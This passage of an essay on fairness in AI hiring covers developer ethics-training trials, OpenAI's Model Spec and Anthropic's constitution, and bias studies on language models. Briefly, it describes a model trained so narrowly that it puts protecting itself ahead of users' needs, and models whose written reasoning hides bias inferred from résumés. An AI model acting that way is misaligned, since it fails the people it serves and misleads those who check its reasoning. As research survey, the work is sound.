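A convincing trial would need many development teams, for example at companies that make hiring tools. Researchers could randomly assign half of the teams to hold Socratic dialogues about fairness. The others would spend the same time discussing another subject, such as data security, so that extra attention alone could not explain any difference. Separately, the researchers could give a random half of all the teams a technical workshop on testing for bias. They could then see whether the dialogues work alone, or only when teams also know how to test for bias.

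Assessors who didn't know which training each team had received would measure the tools in use. They would have to choose a fairness measure in advance, such as the difference between the share of qualified men and the share of qualified women that a tool rejects. A panel would also have to review samples of rejected applicants to judge who was qualified.

Suppose the gap without training averages 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6 points between teams. The researchers want a four-in-five chance of detecting a reduction to 7 points. The number of teams they need with and without the dialogue is roughly:

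n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 / 3)² ≈ 63

The trial would need about 126 teams. About half as many would be enough if researchers also measured each team's tool before the training and the gaps before and after had a correlation of 0.7. Researchers could also give some teams the workshop without enlarging the trial, as long as neither kind of training changed the other's effect.

The researchers should also record whether teams tested for bias, whether they reported problems and whether managers delayed a release. If trained teams reported more problems but their tools were no fairer, the next step would be to change managers' incentives or improve technical skills, not to hold more dialogues.

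A trained team might abandon a biased tool and leave the decisions to recruiters, as Amsterdam left them to caseworkers. If the researchers compared only released tools, they would miss what happened to applicants after a cancellation. They should therefore measure the gap in whatever process each employer ended up using.

Recruiting enough teams would be expensive, and companies may not want outsiders to measure how their products discriminate. A university could run a much cheaper trial by changing the order of a course like Colorado's. A random half of the students would have the fairness lectures before building the hiring model, and the rest would have them afterwards. The teachers would compare the bias in the two groups' models. This would measure the models students build as well as their opinions, though it couldn't show how graduates would behave under a deadline.

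## Fairness principles written for the AI model itself

Testing a fairness principle on a language model is much easier than running a good trial of ethics training, which might need more than a hundred development teams. Researchers can change one sentence of the model's instructions and compare its decisions on thousands of applicants. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish principles addressed to their models and train the models to follow them. A business that uses one of these models can add its own instructions in the prompt, the text the model receives with each task.

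In simple tests, a plain instruction not to discriminate can remove most of the measured bias. Such instructions have worked less reliably in realistic hiring tasks, and someone still has to decide what counts as fair.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a section called "Uphold fairness". Under this section, the model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When the model helps someone make a decision, it shouldn't show preference based on protected traits unless this is "legally or contextually required", and it should apply the same standards in similar situations. In the main example, a user asks the model to grade a proof by a student called Mike, then an identical proof by another called Maria. Giving Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5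 would break the rule.

The section has "root" authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override it. An employer can't instruct the model to prefer men, but could instruct it to argue against affirmative action, because the default of presenting issues objectively has lower authority. The Model Spec thus separates unequal treatment of people from political slant, which the US rules on ideological neutrality mainly address.

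The example of Mike and Maria is an easy case of direct discrimination. The section helps less with indirect discrimination because, like Microsoft's instruction to treat similar people similarly, it doesn't specify whether a detail such as a career break is irrelevant.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Fairness is not one of the five, though care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees the values as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character.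 In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, was a list of short principles. One was to choose the response that was "least racist and sexist". Its replacement from January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, is far longer and is mostly explanation. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". They want Claude to have practical wisdom, much as Hagendorff wants developers to have it. One of their reasons is that a narrow rule can have broad side effects. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead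 of the user's needs.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where fairness appears | A section of its own | In a list of values for Claude to weigh |
| Firmest rule | No preference based on protected traits, with exceptions | No help with illegal discrimination against users |
| Position of a job applicant whom the model assesses | The section covers decisions about her | She is a third party whose interests Claude should weigh |
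| Measure or threshold | None | None |

The third row matters because Anthropic's firmest rule on discrimination protects the people who talk to Claude, and the user of a hiring tool is normally the recruiter. A rejected applicant therefore has to rely more on the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. They also accept that rules make most sense when errors do serious harm or judgement may be unreliable. Hiring seems to be such a case, since a model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of applicants who never see how it assessed them.

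Neither document contains a fairness measure, for good reason. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against prescribing outcomes, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, for systems whose uses their developers can't foresee. Selection rates don't apply when a model is writing a poem, for example. The paper recommends that developers disclose information about the system and evaluate it under different designs and inputs, so that people can act on the results once they know the context. This leaves the choice of measure to the employer or whoever builds the hiring tool.

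### One general principle or many specific ones

Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, uses written principles in place of much of the human feedback that companies usually collect. A model writes two answers to a question, and a model then picks the one that better fits a principle. The company uses many such choices to train a scoring model, then trains the original model to write answers that score well. Changing the principle changes the choices and, eventually, the model's behaviour.

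*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare principles aimed at specific behaviours, such as stating a desire for power or self-preservation, with a single general principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised well from the single principle. They became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention it. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

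This is a better result for abstract principles than their critics might expect, but the model still has to fill in the missing detail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that it interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. This is probably a bigger problem for fairness than for power-seeking. Few people want a chatbot to seek power, but people disagree about whether a fair employer should make allowances for unequal schooling. A model told only to be fair would adopt some answer to that question, and the company might not know which.

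The phrasing of a principle matters as well as its level of abstraction. *C3AI* (2025) compared 185 principles and found that those describing good behaviour matched people's preferences better than those describing a character trait or prohibiting something, but models trained on a set of principles followed the prohibitions better. "Do not favour either sex" might therefore work better in training than "treat the sexes equally", even if people prefer the second. The researchers also cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15, including two about equality, and the shorter list improved safety without much loss of reasoning ability.

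### Telling a model not to discriminate

Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested instructions against bias in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to write 70 scenarios that called for a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or offer a job. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 questions in total. For each question, they recorded the probability that Claude 2 gave to "yes".

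They measured discrimination as a difference in log odds from a 60-year-old white man:

score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the probability of a "yes" for the applicant and q is the same probability for the white man. If q is 50% and p is 73%, the score is about 1. With no added instruction, the model favoured women and non-white applicants but disadvantaged older people.

The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompt. In some versions, they wrote that it was really important not to discriminate, repeating "really" up to four times. In others, they stated that discrimination was illegal, or asked the model to decide as if it had not been told about protected characteristics. Several of these instructions greatly reduced the differences, and the model's decisions otherwise stayed much the same.

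An instruction to ignore protected characteristics is much more specific than "be fair" because it adopts one definition of fairness. The test used the same definition, comparing applicants who differed only in age, gender and race. It could therefore miss indirect discrimination, as could the gender audit of the engineers' algorithms. The test also used short descriptions of invented applicants, and the researchers did not endorse using language models for such decisions.

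Telling a model not to discriminate can also make it overcorrect. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), another Anthropic team asked models whether to admit law students to a course, changing only the student's race. The largest model favoured white students by about 3 percentage points. When the researchers told it not to discriminate and to reason before answering, it favoured black students by about 7 points.

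Instructions to avoid bias have had some success in a test of lending decisions. Donald Bowen and colleagues built test cases from real US mortgage applications for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval by the model. Telling the model to use no bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals, but only reduced the gap in recommended interest rates.

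The results in hiring are less encouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models résumés that were identical except for signs of race and gender. Anti-bias instructions worked in a simple version of the task. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of black and female candidates. With a 12-point gap, if 40% of white candidates got an interview, 52% of equally qualified black candidates would. The ratio of those rates is 0.77, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

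The models could also infer race or gender from details such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of bias. An employer that deleted names and read the model's explanations might therefore miss the bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success identifying and neutralising patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender. This usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

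The mortgage and hiring results differ in direction and in how well the instructions worked, so neither reliably predicts what a model will do in another task. Even the format of the question can matter. In a 2025 experiment, David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, swapping the names between résumés. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Discrimination law doesn't cover a candidate's position in a prompt, but position is clearly irrelevant to the decision. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) uses a similar two-candidate design in which each person's background contains facts relevant to the decision.

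Ignoring group membership entirely would not always be fair, though. *AI's Fairness Problem*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes résumé-screening tools that can't distinguish membership of a "Women in STEM" group from membership of a "Men in STEM" group. The research behind it found that prompts meant to reduce bias can make models worse at recognising differences between groups, even factual ones.

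Most of these studies concern people a model assesses. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* instead tested whether users' names changed the answers they got. It covered 66 tasks, six models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. The study was mostly in English. A good result for users is also weak evidence of how the same models would rank job applicants.

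### When the model's principles conflict

OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the document. Another model grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

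These figures are weak evidence about fairness because the test has fewer than three conversations per point on average. A model that passed all three conversations on a point could still fail as many as 63% of similar ones. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and note that the test uses simple, everyday situations.

Their grading method is better evidence of how abstract the principles are. In theory, the grader needs only the Model Spec, but grading was more accurate when each conversation came with a short note on what compliance meant in that case. Researchers reviewed every note. So people still had to specify the principles case by case, even though both the model being tested and its grader had a long and detailed document to work from.

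Conflicts between principles cause more trouble. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. One asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets a company's profits against social equity. The 12 models they tested, from four companies, gave significantly different responses in more than 70,000 cases.

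On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most with each other, they were also 5 to 13 times more likely to break the Model Spec frequently. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to contradictions and gaps in the document. Three models they used as judges agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied, which suggests that some passages can be read in more than one way. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the study can't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Companies can still use the method to find passages that need rewriting.

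### What carries over to human developers

In the hiring experiments, instructions to models lost much of their effect once the task became more realistic. The engineers who received a reminder about bias showed a somewhat similar result, writing more accurate algorithms that were hardly less biased. The causes are probably different, because a developer may drop a bias check under pressure from a deadline or a manager, whereas a model doesn't risk losing a job and wouldn't do better with an extra week.

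Models are also much easier to study than people. The experiment on the ACM code, with 105 professionals, could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a vignette. With 10,000 model decisions, half under each wording, researchers could detect a difference as small as about 3 points. But those decisions all come from one model, which a company may replace within months. An employer would do better to test the current model on its own job descriptions, and repeat the test after every update, than to trust a published result.

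Such testing can't show which measure of fairness to use. In the earlier hiring example, a model that made no mistakes would treat identical applicants identically, as OpenAI's 2025 text requires, and select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to give weight to group membership, which the text prohibits unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI's wording therefore favours identical treatment over equal selection rates, at least for individual decisions. A model that sees one application at a time also can't calculate a selection rate, so the employer would have to add up the results and decide whether the difference is acceptable.
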